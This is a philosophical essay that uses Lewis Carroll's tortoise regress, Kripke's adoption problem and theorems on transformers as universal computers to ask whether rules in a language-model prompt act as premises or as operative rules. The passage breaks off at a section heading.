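# Rules stated in a prompt and rules embodied in a model's weights

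## Carroll's tortoise and a model that is given a rule

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and people direct it mainly by writing prompts. A prompt often contains rules, such as "refund only orders less than thirty days old," "answer in French," or "flag every invoice that lacks a number." The model also has weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it turns input into output and that stay the same while it answers. When a model applies a written rule correctly, both the rule and the weights contribute. It is not obvious whether the written rule governs what the model does or is one more piece of information that the model handles by rules it already had.

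Philosophers of logic have argued for more than a century over a similar question about human reasoners. They usually start from a three-page comic dialogue by Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice in Wonderland* and was also a mathematician and logician.

### The dialogue

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a note in the April 1895 issue of the journal *Mind*, takes up the two runners of Zeno's paradox after their race. Achilles has caught the Tortoise, against Zeno's argument that he never could, and is sitting on its back with a notebook. The Tortoise asks him to write down a small piece of Euclid:

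- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that Z follows logically from A and B, so that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then describes two readers who do not accept Z. One grants that Z would follow but doubts A and B. The other accepts A and B but not the "Hypothetical", the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles agrees with the Tortoise that such readers might exist and that neither is yet "under any logical necessity to accept Z as true".

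Now the Tortoise announces that it will play the reader who accepts A and B and not the Hypothetical, and it invites Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept the missing conditional. It does so cheerfully, provided he writes it in the notebook:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

With A, B and C on the page, Achilles claims Z. But the Tortoise points out that he is relying on something further, and that somebody might fail to see that as well. Achilles admits that somebody might, and asks for it too:

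- D: If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D. Achilles declares the race over and says that Logic would now force the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise asks him to write that down too, and it becomes E, which says that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator passes by again some months later, Achilles is still writing and the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has accepted everything he asked it to accept except Z. It counts a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to come.

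### Where Achilles goes wrong

Carroll does not say where Achilles goes wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay on the limits of argument, *Created Already In Motion* (2008), places the mistake where Achilles allows that a reader might accept A and B but not the Hypothetical. That seems slightly too early. Such readers exist, since people often miss consequences of what they believe, and Achilles can admit this without weakening his position. The damaging admission comes a line later, when he agrees that this reader is under no logical necessity to accept Z. He had just agreed that Z follows from A and B. If it does, then A and B cannot both be true with Z false, whatever anybody thinks about C, so the reader is under that necessity even without seeing it.

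Once Achilles concedes this, C changes from a remark about the argument into a premise that the argument lacked. By the same reasoning, the longer argument from A, B and C to Z lacks the premise "if A, B and C are true, then Z is true". Each added premise creates the need for another, and this endless series is the Carroll regress.

Achilles would have been right to stand firm, but the Tortoise still would not have accepted Z. The dialogue confuses what makes Z follow from the premises with what leads a reasoner to conclude Z. Achilles confuses them when he says Logic would force the Tortoise to accept Z, since a valid argument does not make anyone accept its conclusion. For a machine, the interesting question is what leads it to draw the conclusion.

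Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about how a mind gets from X and "if X then Y" to Y. He argues that it needs a dynamic, a process that adds Y to its beliefs once it holds the other two. A rock has no such process, so it will never conclude Y, however many conditionals it is given. Writing the dynamic down does not help, because a written description does not carry itself out. A commenter objected that the Tortoise could demand a second dynamic to run the first, then a third to run the second. The reply in the thread was that a dynamic is something a system does, not a statement, so the Tortoise has no further statement to ask for. Another reader made a stronger objection, that a reasoner's having to start somewhere does not show that it has started in the right place. This is true, and it limits Yudkowsky's point, because a dynamic explains how a system reached a conclusion but does not show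 that the rule it followed was a good one.

### Premises and rules of inference

A premise is a statement that a reasoner accepts as true and may draw inferences from. A rule of inference permits a step from some statements to another. Once C is written down, the Tortoise keeps declining to use modus ponens, or detachment, the rule that permits inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q".

A rule of inference is easy to confuse with the statement that corresponds to it. For modus ponens, that statement is that if P, and if P then Q, then Q, which a person can believe or teach. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, begin from the difference between believing that a logical principle is sound and using it in one's reasoning. Formal logic illustrates this difference, since a system with axioms but no rules of inference proves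 only its axioms, while a system with rules but no axioms, such as the natural deduction taught in many introductory courses, proves a great deal.

Finn (2019), in *The Adoption Problem and Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic*, takes the lesson of the dialogue to be that an argument's own inference rules cannot serve as its premises. This is slightly too strong if taken literally, since the argument stays valid when C is added to A and B. But C contributes nothing to the inference until somebody applies a rule to it, and that rule is not among the premises. A rule is *operative* if it governs the step from premises to conclusion, whether or not it is written down.

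Finn also observes that rules of inference share a general, conditional form. Each covers every case of some kind and specifies what to do if such a case arises. So anyone applying a written rule has to recognise that a case falls under it, and then infer from the conditional what to do.

### The parts of a language model

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. More precisely, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. The software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. In a forward pass, the vectors go through the layers of the network, where the weights transform them to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks a token, usually one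 of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

A prompt does not change a model's weights. Llama 3.1 405B has the same 405 billion trained numbers before the prompt arrives and after the answer is complete. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a prompt changes only the context and the activations, which are temporary values inside the network, and whatever the model learned from the prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

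Attention lets one position in the text draw on others. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, each layer of the network computes, for every token, a mixture of information from other tokens, with larger shares for the more relevant ones. In their example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", the position of "it" can draw heavily on "class". The network computes these shares anew for each input, using fixed weights. In models that write from left to right, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so a question at the end of a prompt can draw on the whole prompt, and a rule at the top can affect everything below it.

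Training on huge amounts of raw text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early failure of this kind, in which a user asked for a French translation of "The small dog" and the model responded in English with "The small dog crossed the road." Instruction tuning trains the model further on requests paired with good responses, adjusting its weights so that it tends to do what the prompt asks. The chat assistants most people have used are tuned models.

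### Tam the zorp

Here is a prompt with a rule in it:

> Every zorp that is blick is dax. Tam is a zorp. Tam is blick. Is Tam dax?

Current models easily get this right. Because the words are nonsense, the model can't use general knowledge to decide whether Tam is dax. A single "yes" is still weak evidence that it used the rule, since a random guess between "yes" and "no" would be right half the time. Changing the facts gives a better test. If "Tam is blick" is deleted, the rule no longer gives any answer about Tam, so a model that still answers "yes" was probably not using the rule to begin with.

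What would it take to get from the prompt to the answer by way of the rule? Boghossian and Wright use the example of castling in chess. A player who works from the statement of the rule checks that her king and rook have not moved, that the squares between them are empty, that the king is not in check, and that no square it crosses or lands on is under attack. If all that holds, she concludes that she may castle. Before any of it, she has to take a rule about kings and rooks in general and see the pieces on her own board as a case of it. The question about Tam divides up in the same way:

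1. Match the rule to Tam. "Every zorp that is blick is dax" gives "If Tam is a zorp and Tam is blick, then Tam is dax". This is a schematic substitution, the step from a general pattern to one of its instances.
2. Check the conditions. There are two, and the prompt has a sentence for each.
3. Detach the conclusion. From the conditional and its fulfilled conditions, modus ponens gives "Tam is dax", and so the answer "yes".

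The prompt contains none of these steps, only a rule, two facts and a question. The layout matches Carroll's, with the zorp rule as A, the facts about Tam as B, and "Tam is dax" as Z.

One could try to write the steps into the prompt. Adding "If Tam is a zorp and Tam is blick, then Tam is dax" removes the need to match the rule to Tam, but somebody or something still has to check the conditions and detach the conclusion. Adding "Whenever the conditions of a rule hold, accept its conclusion" supplies another general conditional, like C in the notebook. Somebody or something has to match it to the zorp rule, check that its condition holds, and detach its conclusion. However long the prompt grows, whatever gets from its text to "yes" is not another line of that text. Carroll was writing about readers and Yudkowsky about minds and programs in general, so this application to prompts goes beyond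 what either of them argued. It also leaves open what gets from the text to "yes", and whether that should be called a rule.

Many models now reason in writing before they answer, and they may write out all three steps. The same question then arises for each written step, because the model produces each one through forward passes of its own. The three steps describe what the answer logically requires, and they need not correspond to three events inside the network. A network might reach the answer in one jump, or by a route that nobody would have thought to write down.

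### Guidance and conformity

Suppose the model answers correctly about Tam and continues to do so as the facts change. Whether it is following the zorp rule depends on what following a rule is, and Boghossian and Wright set out two accounts. On the guidance account, a reasoner with a practice of following a rule R has a disposition to conform to R, and has it "as a result of guidance by R". There has to be a real connection from the content of the rule to the behaviour. On the conformity account, the reasoner only needs to be "appropriately" disposed to conform to R. Boghossian and Wright put "appropriately" in quotation marks themselves, leaving defenders of this account to explain which dispositions qualify. They do not take a side between the two accounts.

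Two chess players might both avoid illegal castling for different reasons. One read the rule in a book and acts on it. The other picked up the habit because opponents kept making her take back illegal moves, and she has never had the rule in mind in any form. Both follow the rule on the conformity account, if her disposition is of the appropriate sort, but only the first does on the guidance account.

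Counting right answers will not separate these cases, and it may not even show whether a system has a rule at all. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) reports a distinction that the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum draw between being disposed to act in line with a rule and having the rule built into one's architecture. A system can have the disposition without the built-in rule, or have the rule built in and seldom act in line with it because other things interfere.

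Guidance sounds like the richer notion, and it brings back the Tortoise's regress. On one natural account, a reasoner follows a rule by inferring from a statement of the rule what to do in the case at hand. But if inferring itself requires following a rule, every inference needs another before it, and nobody ever makes the first one. Boghossian and Wright conclude that we must give up one of these two assumptions. Anyone who wants to keep guidance therefore needs a kind that works without inference. Boghossian and Wright think ordinary life has examples, such as a tennis player who resolves to come to the net on his first serve and stay back on his second, and then does so without working it out each time.

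They also set aside the possibility that a statement of a rule might merely trigger a new habit in whoever reads it, through a causal route that doesn't involve grasping its content. They see no philosophical difficulty in this, though it would be close to miraculous in a human being. It is a real possibility in a language model, where the prompt certainly causes the output but may not guide it in their sense.

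### Two questions and four views

Everyone agrees that the weights and the prompt both matter when a model answers correctly about Tam, but there are two disagreements. The first is about what does the inferring. It could be the weights alone, the prompt as the weights execute it, a temporary arrangement that the forward pass builds out of both, or nothing, because no inferring takes place. The second is about whether the sentence about zorps is a premise or an operative rule. An answer to the first question does not settle the second. Someone may hold that the weights do all the inferring and still count the zorp rule as operative, much as a line of code governs what a computer does although the processor does all the computing.

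Four views divide the ground:

- A rule in the prompt is only a premise, and whatever does the inferring was in the weights beforehand, a position close to what philosophers know as the adoption problem, Saul Kripke's argument that nobody can take up the most basic rules of inference just by accepting a statement of them.
- The prompt is a program and the weights run it, so that the zorp rule is operative for as long as the model is working on that prompt.
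- The prompt acts as a temporary change to the weights, an idea with a relative in *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026), which argues that these networks build new transformations for each input as they run, on top of what training fixed.
- The model associates and follows no rule: Gottlieb and colleagues hold that if language models think at all, they think only by association, in which case "yes" comes after the prompt about Tam in roughly the way that "cat" comes after "Curiosity killed the", an example from Millière and Buckner.

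## View one: a rule in the prompt is only a premise

On this view, a model that answers "yes" about Tam learned to combine statements and draw conclusions during training, and that ability is in its weights. The prompt supplied a general statement, two particular ones and a question. The zorp rule is a piece of information like "Tam is blick", only more general.

### Ryle's pupil and Quine's conventions

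Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, retold Carroll's story in the 1940s as a scene between a teacher and a pupil. The pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument, but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher offers him the same conditionals that Achilles wrote down, and the pupil accepts each one but still does not see it. The blog post *Ryle's Lewis Carroll Argument* (2012) quotes Ryle's diagnosis: "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason."

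The pupil has all the information he needs but lacks an ability. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to perform an operation, so it is knowing how to do something, not knowing that something is so.

Ryle was attacking the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a truth or an instruction and then acting on it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains, he counted following instructions, such as recipes and maps, among the things that themselves take intelligence. People make mistakes in following them, need correction and improve with practice, so explaining intelligent action by appeal to instructions leaves the intelligent use of instructions unexplained. Similarly, a model given the rule "Refund only orders less than thirty days old" still has to find the order date and compare it with today's date, which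 it can do well or badly, so the rule alone doesn't make it competent at refunds. If two models get the same prompt and only one applies the rule correctly, the prompt cannot explain the difference.

That comparison is good evidence that the weights matter, but the reverse comparison is evidence that the prompt matters too. One model given two different refund rules will make different refunds, and its weights cannot explain the difference.

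The American logician W. V. O. Quine had put the regress to another use in his 1936 essay "Truth by Convention". Conventionalists held that the truths of logic are true because people have decided to treat them as true. There are infinitely many such truths, too many to decide on one at a time, so the conventions have to be general, each covering every statement of a certain form. But then, to find out that a particular statement is true by convention, someone has to infer it from a general convention. Logic therefore cannot come from the conventions, because, in Quine's words, "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions".

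Carroll's Tortoise has a conditional about the particular triangle in front of it but refuses to draw the conclusion. Quine's difficulty comes earlier, in applying a general statement to a particular case. For Tam, that step is the schematic substitution.

Quine did see a way out for the conventionalist, since people might adopt conventions through their behaviour and put them into words afterwards. But he saw no point in still calling these conventions, because the behaviour would look just like that of people who firmly believed in logic. Language models come close to this case, because training on text shapes how a model handles "if" and "every" whether or not any of the text explains those words.

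### The raven in the dark room

In 1951 Quine proposed that the laws of logic are hypotheses much like those of physics, and that people might revise them to simplify their science. Saul Kripke replied in 1974, in a seminar at Princeton and a lecture at Pittsburgh, with an argument close to the one Quine had used against the conventionalists. He argued that accepting a logical law as a hypothesis is useless to anyone who cannot draw consequences from it, and that drawing consequences takes logic.

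Kripke imagines a man who cannot use universal instantiation, the rule that permits the step from "All Fs are G" to the conclusion that any particular F is G. The man believes that all ravens are black, but he does not conclude that a raven in a dark room, where he cannot see it, is black. Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies its instances, and he believes it. He also agrees that "All ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "This raven is black" is an instance of it. But he is still not sure that he has to accept anything about this raven. Boghossian and Wright quote Kripke's remark that telling the man the principle "would do him no good".

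The man accepts everything he hears and, unlike the Tortoise, would draw the conclusion if he could. He is therefore a better analogy for a language model, which can fail to apply a rule in its prompt without resisting it.

Romina Birman, who earlier published as Romina Padró, named this difficulty the adoption problem and gave it its standard form. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, Birman (2023) describes adoption as a two-phase process in which someone accepts a basic logical principle and then, because of that, develops a practice of inferring in line with it. She claims that nobody can adopt certain basic principles this way. Anyone who already infers in line with such a principle has no need to adopt it, and accepting it would not enable anyone else to use it. Lixandru (2025), in *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem*, points out that Kripke went further and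 denied that anyone can adopt any logical principle. View one depends only on Birman's narrower claim, whose main examples are universal instantiation and modus ponens.

It helps to see exactly where the man gets stuck. According to Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, Birman's account asks him to make two inferences:

- All universal statements imply their instances, and "All ravens are black" is a universal statement, so "All ravens are black" implies its instances.
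- All ravens are black, and this is a raven, so this raven is black.

The inference about statements is supposed to enable him to make the inference about the raven, but both have the same form, and by hypothesis he cannot make inferences of that form. He cannot reach the conclusion that the raven is black by any argument that starts from what he accepts and uses only the rules he has. Fairbank and Hlobil stress that this is not a guess about his psychology.

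Someone might reply that a real person, on hearing the principle, would simply come to see the connection. Kripke's supporters ask how that would differ from gaining the ability by swallowing a pill or being hit on the head.

### Why following the statement takes the rule

Boghossian and Wright reconstruct the argument in a more general form. Their version assumes what they call the Inferential Model of Rule-Following, on which a reasoner follows a rule by inferring from a statement of it. They then ask what following universal instantiation in this way would require. Roughly, the rule is that for any F and G, given the premise that all Fs are G, you may infer that if this thing is an F, it is G.

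Suppose a thinker has this rule in front of her and also believes that all swans are white. She has to recognize her belief about swans as a case of "all Fs are G", which takes universal instantiation. Then she has to reason that, since she has a premise of the right kind, she may draw the conclusion, which takes modus ponens. So she needs both rules to follow universal instantiation. The same goes for modus ponens, because its statement is also general and conditional. On this model, no one can first come to reason by either rule by accepting a statement of it.

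Yudkowsky's point about dynamics gives a similar result for any mind, natural or artificial. *Created Already In Motion* also describes a gap between reaching a conclusion and acting on it. A mind that carries out modus ponens might believe that if a toddler is on the train tracks, then pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle", and also believe that a toddler is on the tracks. It will conclude that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it will do nothing unless it also has a dynamic that passes fuzzle things to whatever controls its actions. Believing that fuzzle things ought to go there does not help. Even a proof that minds with this dynamic are better would help only if the mind already rewrites itself in response to such proofs.

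This gap matters because most rules in prompts are orders. Given "Answer in French" and a question, a model might work out that the answer should be in French and then state that conclusion in English. The model also has to follow the rule when it writes, and it usually learns to do this through instruction tuning.

### The argument for a language model

Ryle, Quine and Kripke wrote about human reasoners. Applied to a model, their points make the following argument:

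1. The prompt about Tam consists of sentences: the zorp rule, two facts and a question.
2. Getting from these sentences to "yes" takes a schematic substitution and a detachment, or something with the same effect.
3. No sentence in the prompt carries out either operation, and neither would any sentence that somebody added.
4. So something other than the prompt carries them out, and all the model has apart from the prompt is its weights.
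5. So the weights do the inferring.
6. Whatever an inference works on without carrying it out is a premise, so the zorp rule is a premise.

Step 1 should be uncontroversial. A command is neither true nor false, so strictly it cannot be a premise, but "Refund only recent orders" is easily restated as "The company wants refunds only for recent orders". Lixandru also argues that the adoption problem arises whatever a rule's wording, because the difficulty lies in applying the rule.

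Step 2 is a claim about what any route from the prompt to the answer has to achieve, so it does not depend on how the network is organised inside. Some philosophers deny that the operations involved are logical inferences. Fairbank and Hlobil report Corine Besson's view that they come down to recognising patterns as the same, and Cohnitz and Nicolai's view that anybody who speaks a language can already perform them. Both positions are compatible with view one, because an ability to recognise patterns must also be there before the prompt arrives. The more serious objection to step 2 is that the model may reach "yes" by association, without applying the rule.

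The argument is strongest at step 3, which the regress supports, because adding a statement of modus ponens to the prompt only adds another sentence to apply. But step 3 is a narrow claim. A sentence cannot lift a box, yet saying "Please lift that box" to the right person gets the box lifted. Step 3 is true in the same way, and it leaves open whether a sentence can bring about whatever applies the rule.

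Step 4 does not account for the possibility that the operations leading to "yes" belong to a temporary arrangement of activations, which the weights compute from the prompt and which would not exist without the zorp rule. A defender of view one can answer that the weights built this arrangement and would have built the same one at any earlier time, given the same prompt. This is correct, and it means that a model can do nothing with a rule that its weights do not make possible. It does not show that the weights produce the answer alone, so step 5 should claim only that the weights do the inferring, using what the prompt provides.

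Step 6 is the weakest, because an operative rule can govern the inference from premises to conclusion without carrying it out. Whether the zorp rule is a premise also depends on how we divide up the argument. If the premises are "Tam is a zorp" and "Tam is blick", then the zorp rule licenses the conclusion that Tam is dax. If the zorp rule is a third premise, then universal instantiation and modus ponens license the conclusion. Both descriptions are correct, and logic alone does not favour either.

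Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, gives a similar example from photography. Lowering a camera's f-stop widens the lens opening, which makes the depth of field shallower. A beginner can treat this generalisation as a fact and reason from it. An experienced photographer infers the shallower field directly from the lower f-stop, using the generalisation as a rule of inference. Whether it is a premise or a rule therefore depends on how the reasoner uses it.

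Nava's account of this difference gives view one its best defence of step 6. Irene is learning chess and knows how the knight moves. Asked whether a knight on b3 may go to c5, she recalls the statement of the rule, notes that c5 is two squares up and one to the right, and concludes that it may. For Nava, she reaches this result by using other rules she has mastered, such as modus ponens, with the statement as a guide, and is not yet using the knight rule. She will use the knight rule only once she has practised enough to see the knight's moves in one step, without recalling the statement.

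A model with a rule in its prompt resembles Irene as a beginner. If somebody deletes the sentence about zorps, the model can no longer tell whether Tam is dax. Answering the same prompt a million times would not end this dependence, because the model's weights stay the same. So on Nava's definition, the zorp rule never becomes a rule that the model uses.

This is a serious argument, though much of it depends on a definition. One could just as well describe Irene as following the knight rule slowly. Nava also requires an inference to be a single cognitive step, and it is unclear how to count steps in a forward pass, which uses many layers of computation to produce one token.

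### Stated rules that do some work

The regress shows that some rule must operate without being stated in the prompt, but not that every stated rule is inert. If Kripke's man could instantiate general statements, "All ravens are black" would lead him to conclude that the bird in the dark is black, and "All ravens are white" would lead him to conclude that it is white. The general statement could then affect what he infers because he has another rule that he never had to read.

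Boghossian and Wright make a similar point about logic. Even if the original adoption problem is sound, it covers only universal instantiation and modus ponens, and someone who already reasons by these might adopt other logical rules, such as those for "not". A rule about zorps is much further from the basic rules of logic than the rules for "not" are.

They also doubt that the original problem is sound. Fairbank and Hlobil present the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

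- To adopt a principle rationally is to start inferring in line with it in virtue of accepting it.
- This takes an inference from the principle, followed by an inference in line with it.
- For some principles, the inference from the principle already has to be in line with it.
- People can rationally adopt any logical principle.

Kripke and Birman give up the last claim. Boghossian and Wright question the claim about two inferences, which depends on the Inferential Model. Their regress about guidance is already an argument against that model. Besides the tennis player, they describe a woman who keeps losing track of her email and resolves to answer at once any message that calls for an answer. Her resolution can guide her without her working out each time what it requires. If a newly accepted rule of logic could guide someone in this way, that person could follow it without having had it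 beforehand. Boghossian and Wright admit that this kind of guidance needs much more explanation than they give. In a language model, it would mean that the zorp rule directly shapes how the model processes the facts about Tam, without serving as a premise.

The other assumption they question is that the dispositions needed to apply a rule must already be in place when the statement of it arrives. They ask why the statement could not produce, all at once, both the ordinary inferences and the inferences needed to apply the statement itself. A model's weights are fixed, so every disposition they give it exists before the prompt. This seems to support the assumption, but a disposition can be conditional. Imagine a model that reliably draws conclusions by modus ponens when its prompt states the rule, and often fails to when it does not. Before the prompt arrives, this model is already disposed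 to make the inferences if it reads the statement. Adding the statement would then make a real difference. Carroll's dialogue would not lead one to expect this, but it does not rule it out, because the statement would be acting as a cause and not as a premise.

Boghossian and Wright do not object to a statement that merely causes a practice, and training can build that causal link in a model. The objection about the pill remains, because Birman's supporters want the change to be rational, and a change caused by a pill does not seem rational. This matters a great deal for whether people can choose their logic for good reasons, but less for whether a prompted rule governs what a model does. A rule could govern the model's inferences even if nothing about how the model came to follow it was rational.

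A rule stated in a prompt also differs from a pill that instills a rule. Nava describes a man, Oshi, who takes a pill that rewires his brain so that he can infer "Q" from "P or Q" and "not P". Nava holds that Oshi has not adopted the rule, even if the pill represents it to him, unless the representation guides the change. One sign of guidance would be that changing the rule's content changes the practice to match. If somebody edits the zorp rule to read "Every zorp that is blick is not dax", a competent model's answer changes from "yes" to "no". Nobody can edit Oshi's pill like that. The model's sensitivity to the rule's content may fall short of what Boghossian and Wright mean by guidance, but it shows that the rule does more than trigger the answer.

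### The revised adoption problem

After loosening the original problem, Boghossian and Wright raise another that does not depend on the assumptions they reject. It concerns Harry, a character they take from Birman. Harry has some grasp of the word "all". He might look at a tray and correctly judge that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers. But he never infers "This F is G" from "All Fs are G", and his understanding of "all" does not commit him to doing so.

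Suppose someone tells Harry the rule of universal instantiation. The statement of the rule contains "all" or an equivalent word, which Harry can only understand in the sense it already has for him, so the statement gives him no new instruction. If he does start instantiating after he hears it, the statement must have changed what he means by "all" through something other than its content.

Boghossian and Wright extend this to every logical word whose rules cannot be stated without using that word or an equivalent. Stating such a rule cannot convey it to a reader whose understanding of the word does not already include it, and for any other reader it only spells out an existing commitment. Defining "all" using "not" and "some" only moves the difficulty to those words.

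This helps view one more than the original problem did, because it holds whatever guidance turns out to be. A prompt cannot teach a model from scratch how to use "every", because the lesson would have to use "every" or other logical words, which the model handles as it was trained to. Several replies to the adoption problem also put practice before stated principles. Lixandru thinks that Harry lacks the concept expressed by "all", and that people acquire such concepts through activities, much as children learn numbers by counting and not from a formal principle. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, distinguish accepting a principle from being governed by it. On their account, as Fairbank and Hlobil describe it, Harry needs a coach who tells him when to infer what until he can do it without help. Both proposals aim to solve Harry's problem or to show that it rests on a mistake.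 Applied to a model, they suggest that the problem gets solved in training.

However, the revised problem does not affect the rule about Tam. "Zorp", "blick" and "dax" have no prior meanings that the prompt could conflict with, and the rule relates them to each other using "every" and "is", which the model can already handle. Boghossian and Wright accept that a sentence can explain a new term this way when the reader understands the rest of the sentence.

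Nava disputes the dilemma even for logical words. Suppose Irene instantiates only with names that refer to something, so she will not go from a statement about everything to a statement about Pegasus. Someone then gives her the full rule as a rule about sentences: if a universal sentence is true, so is any sentence that puts a name in place of its variable. To apply this to Pegasus, she only has to instantiate with the word "Pegasus", which exists even though the horse does not. She can therefore use her limited rule for "all" to reach conclusions it did not permit before. This does not help Harry, who cannot instantiate at all. But a model trained on vast amounts of text seems more likely to have part of a logical rule than to lack it altogether, and a written statement of the rule could still add something for such a model.

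## View two: the prompt is a program and the weights run it

The weak point in the argument for view one was its last step, from "the zorp rule carries nothing out" to "the zorp rule is only a premise". Computers give a good reason to doubt that step. A bank's program for refusing withdrawals above a customer's balance is a list of numbers in memory, stored beside the balances, and other software can copy, edit or delete either. The list does nothing by itself, yet it determines which withdrawals go through, and a programmer who wants different refusals changes the list, not the processor.

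On view two, a prompt relates to the weights as that list relates to the processor. Defenders of this view can accept that the weights execute every step and that no sentence in the prompt could. But they hold that a text can govern what happens without executing itself.

### Universal machines

The idea that one fixed machine can run any program goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. The machine is in one of a finite number of states, and a fixed table determines its moves. For example, if the machine is in state 3 and reads 0, it might write 1, move one cell to the right and go to state 5. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that some Turing machine can carry out anything that counts as a computation.

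A machine whose table is for addition only adds. Turing's further discovery was that some machines are universal. A universal machine's table never changes, but its tape starts out with a description of another machine, M, along with M's input. It then works roughly like this:

1. Look up M's current state and the symbol under M's head, both of which the universal machine keeps on its own tape.
2. Search the description of M for the entry that covers this state and symbol.
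3. Write the symbol that the entry calls for, update the record of M's state and shift the marker for M's head.
4. Start again, and stop when M would stop.

Such a machine can be very small. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) use one with 15 states and 2 symbols, so its table needs at most 30 entries.

The universal machine searches the description of M and copies from it as data, but the description also determines what the machine does next. If someone changes one entry, the universal machine behaves as M would with that entry changed, although its own table stays the same.

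Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can be designed to carry out the same instruction from either their weights or their prompt. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes a transformer that acts as one particular Turing machine, with the machine's table built into the weights using five layers per entry. It also describes a universal version that changes a single rule of the design, so that the network looks up the details of each instruction in the activations that the prompt produces.

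### A computer with one instruction

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, by Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), is the closest forerunner of the recent theorems about prompts. They set a transformer's weights by hand so that it executes programs written in its input, which they compare to a punch card. The input has a region for commands, a region for memory and a scratchpad. The network's output becomes its next input, so it can run for as many rounds as a program needs.

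In its simplest form the machine has one command, SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses, A, B and C. It subtracts the number at A from the number at B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to the command at C, and otherwise it goes on to the next one. One instruction is enough to express any program. To add the number in cell A to the number in cell B, for example, take a spare cell Z that holds zero and, ignoring the jumps, do three subtractions:

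- Subtract A from Z, so that Z holds minus A.
- Subtract Z from B, so that B holds the sum.
- Subtract Z from itself, so that Z is ready for use again.

A program counter in the scratchpad holds the address of the current command. The network copies that command into the scratchpad, fetches the two numbers, subtracts, stores the result and updates the counter. This takes at most 13 layers, and a longer program needs more rounds but no more layers. Later researchers have built more practical interpreters. According to *Loom* (2026), Tzamos built an interpreter for WebAssembly, a language that web browsers run, into a seven-layer transformer.

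Giannou and colleagues find the comparison with a processor entertaining, but they point out that the two differ in many details and that their results do not require the comparison to be valid. View two, however, does need some version of it to hold. The paper's input also consists of specially designed vectors rather than words.

### One transformer for every computable function

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved a theorem about prompts made of tokens. A function is computable if some Turing machine computes it. Leaving out the details of encoding, the theorem is:

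A single finite transformer can compute any computable function when given a suitable prompt. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input.

The order of the theorem's clauses matters because it requires a single transformer to compute every computable function. Researchers already knew that each such function has a transformer that computes it, but that result allows a different transformer for each one. The prompt can depend on the function but not on the input. This rules out trivial ways of making the theorem true. A finite network cannot memorise infinitely many functions, and a finite prompt cannot list the answers to infinitely many inputs. The software that encodes the input and extracts the answer cannot be doing the computation either, because it runs too fast to compute the harder functions.

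The proof is a construction. Turing machines can have any number of states and tapes, which makes them awkward to write in a fixed alphabet, so Qiu and colleagues invented a machine that runs a numbered list of simple instructions on two tapes of 0s and 1s. An instruction can move a head left or right, write 0 or 1, jump to another line if the current cell holds 0, jump if it holds 1, or halt. This short program changes a 0 to a 1 and a 1 to a 0:

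- Line 0: if the cell holds 1, go to line 3.
- Line 1: write 1.
- Line 2: halt.
- Line 3: write 0.
- Line 4: halt.

The prompt is this list written in an alphabet of 23 tokens. Most instructions are one token each, but a jump also needs a destination. Programs can be any length, so no finite alphabet has a token for every line number. The prompt instead gives the distance as a row of plus or minus signs, with three plus signs for the jump from line 0 to line 3.

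The transformer runs the program by writing a log. It outputs each move or write instruction it carries out. At a jump, it outputs a mark for whether the condition held and, if so, how far to jump. If the cell holds 1, the log for the program above is "condition held, forward three", "write 0", "halt". If the cell holds 0, it is "condition failed", "write 1", "halt". The network has no tape of its own, so at each step it computes from the log where the heads are and what the current cells hold, and it finds the next instruction in the prompt. The input is also encoded as a log, as if a program had just written it onto the tape.

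If a function takes *t* steps on a two-tape Turing machine, the transformer needs a number of reasoning steps proportional to *t*. For a machine with more tapes, the number grows as *t* log *t*, so a computation of a million steps takes about twenty million reasoning steps, apart from a constant factor. Transformers each built for one function can do it in about *t* steps, so a single network that handles every function is nearly as fast as a specialised one.

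The theorem depends on the reasoning steps. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps cannot, in general, tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, though they show separately that the number of digits required grows only slowly. Finally, it uses a simplified form of attention, in which each position draws only on the positions that match best.

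### Interpreters for ordinary attention

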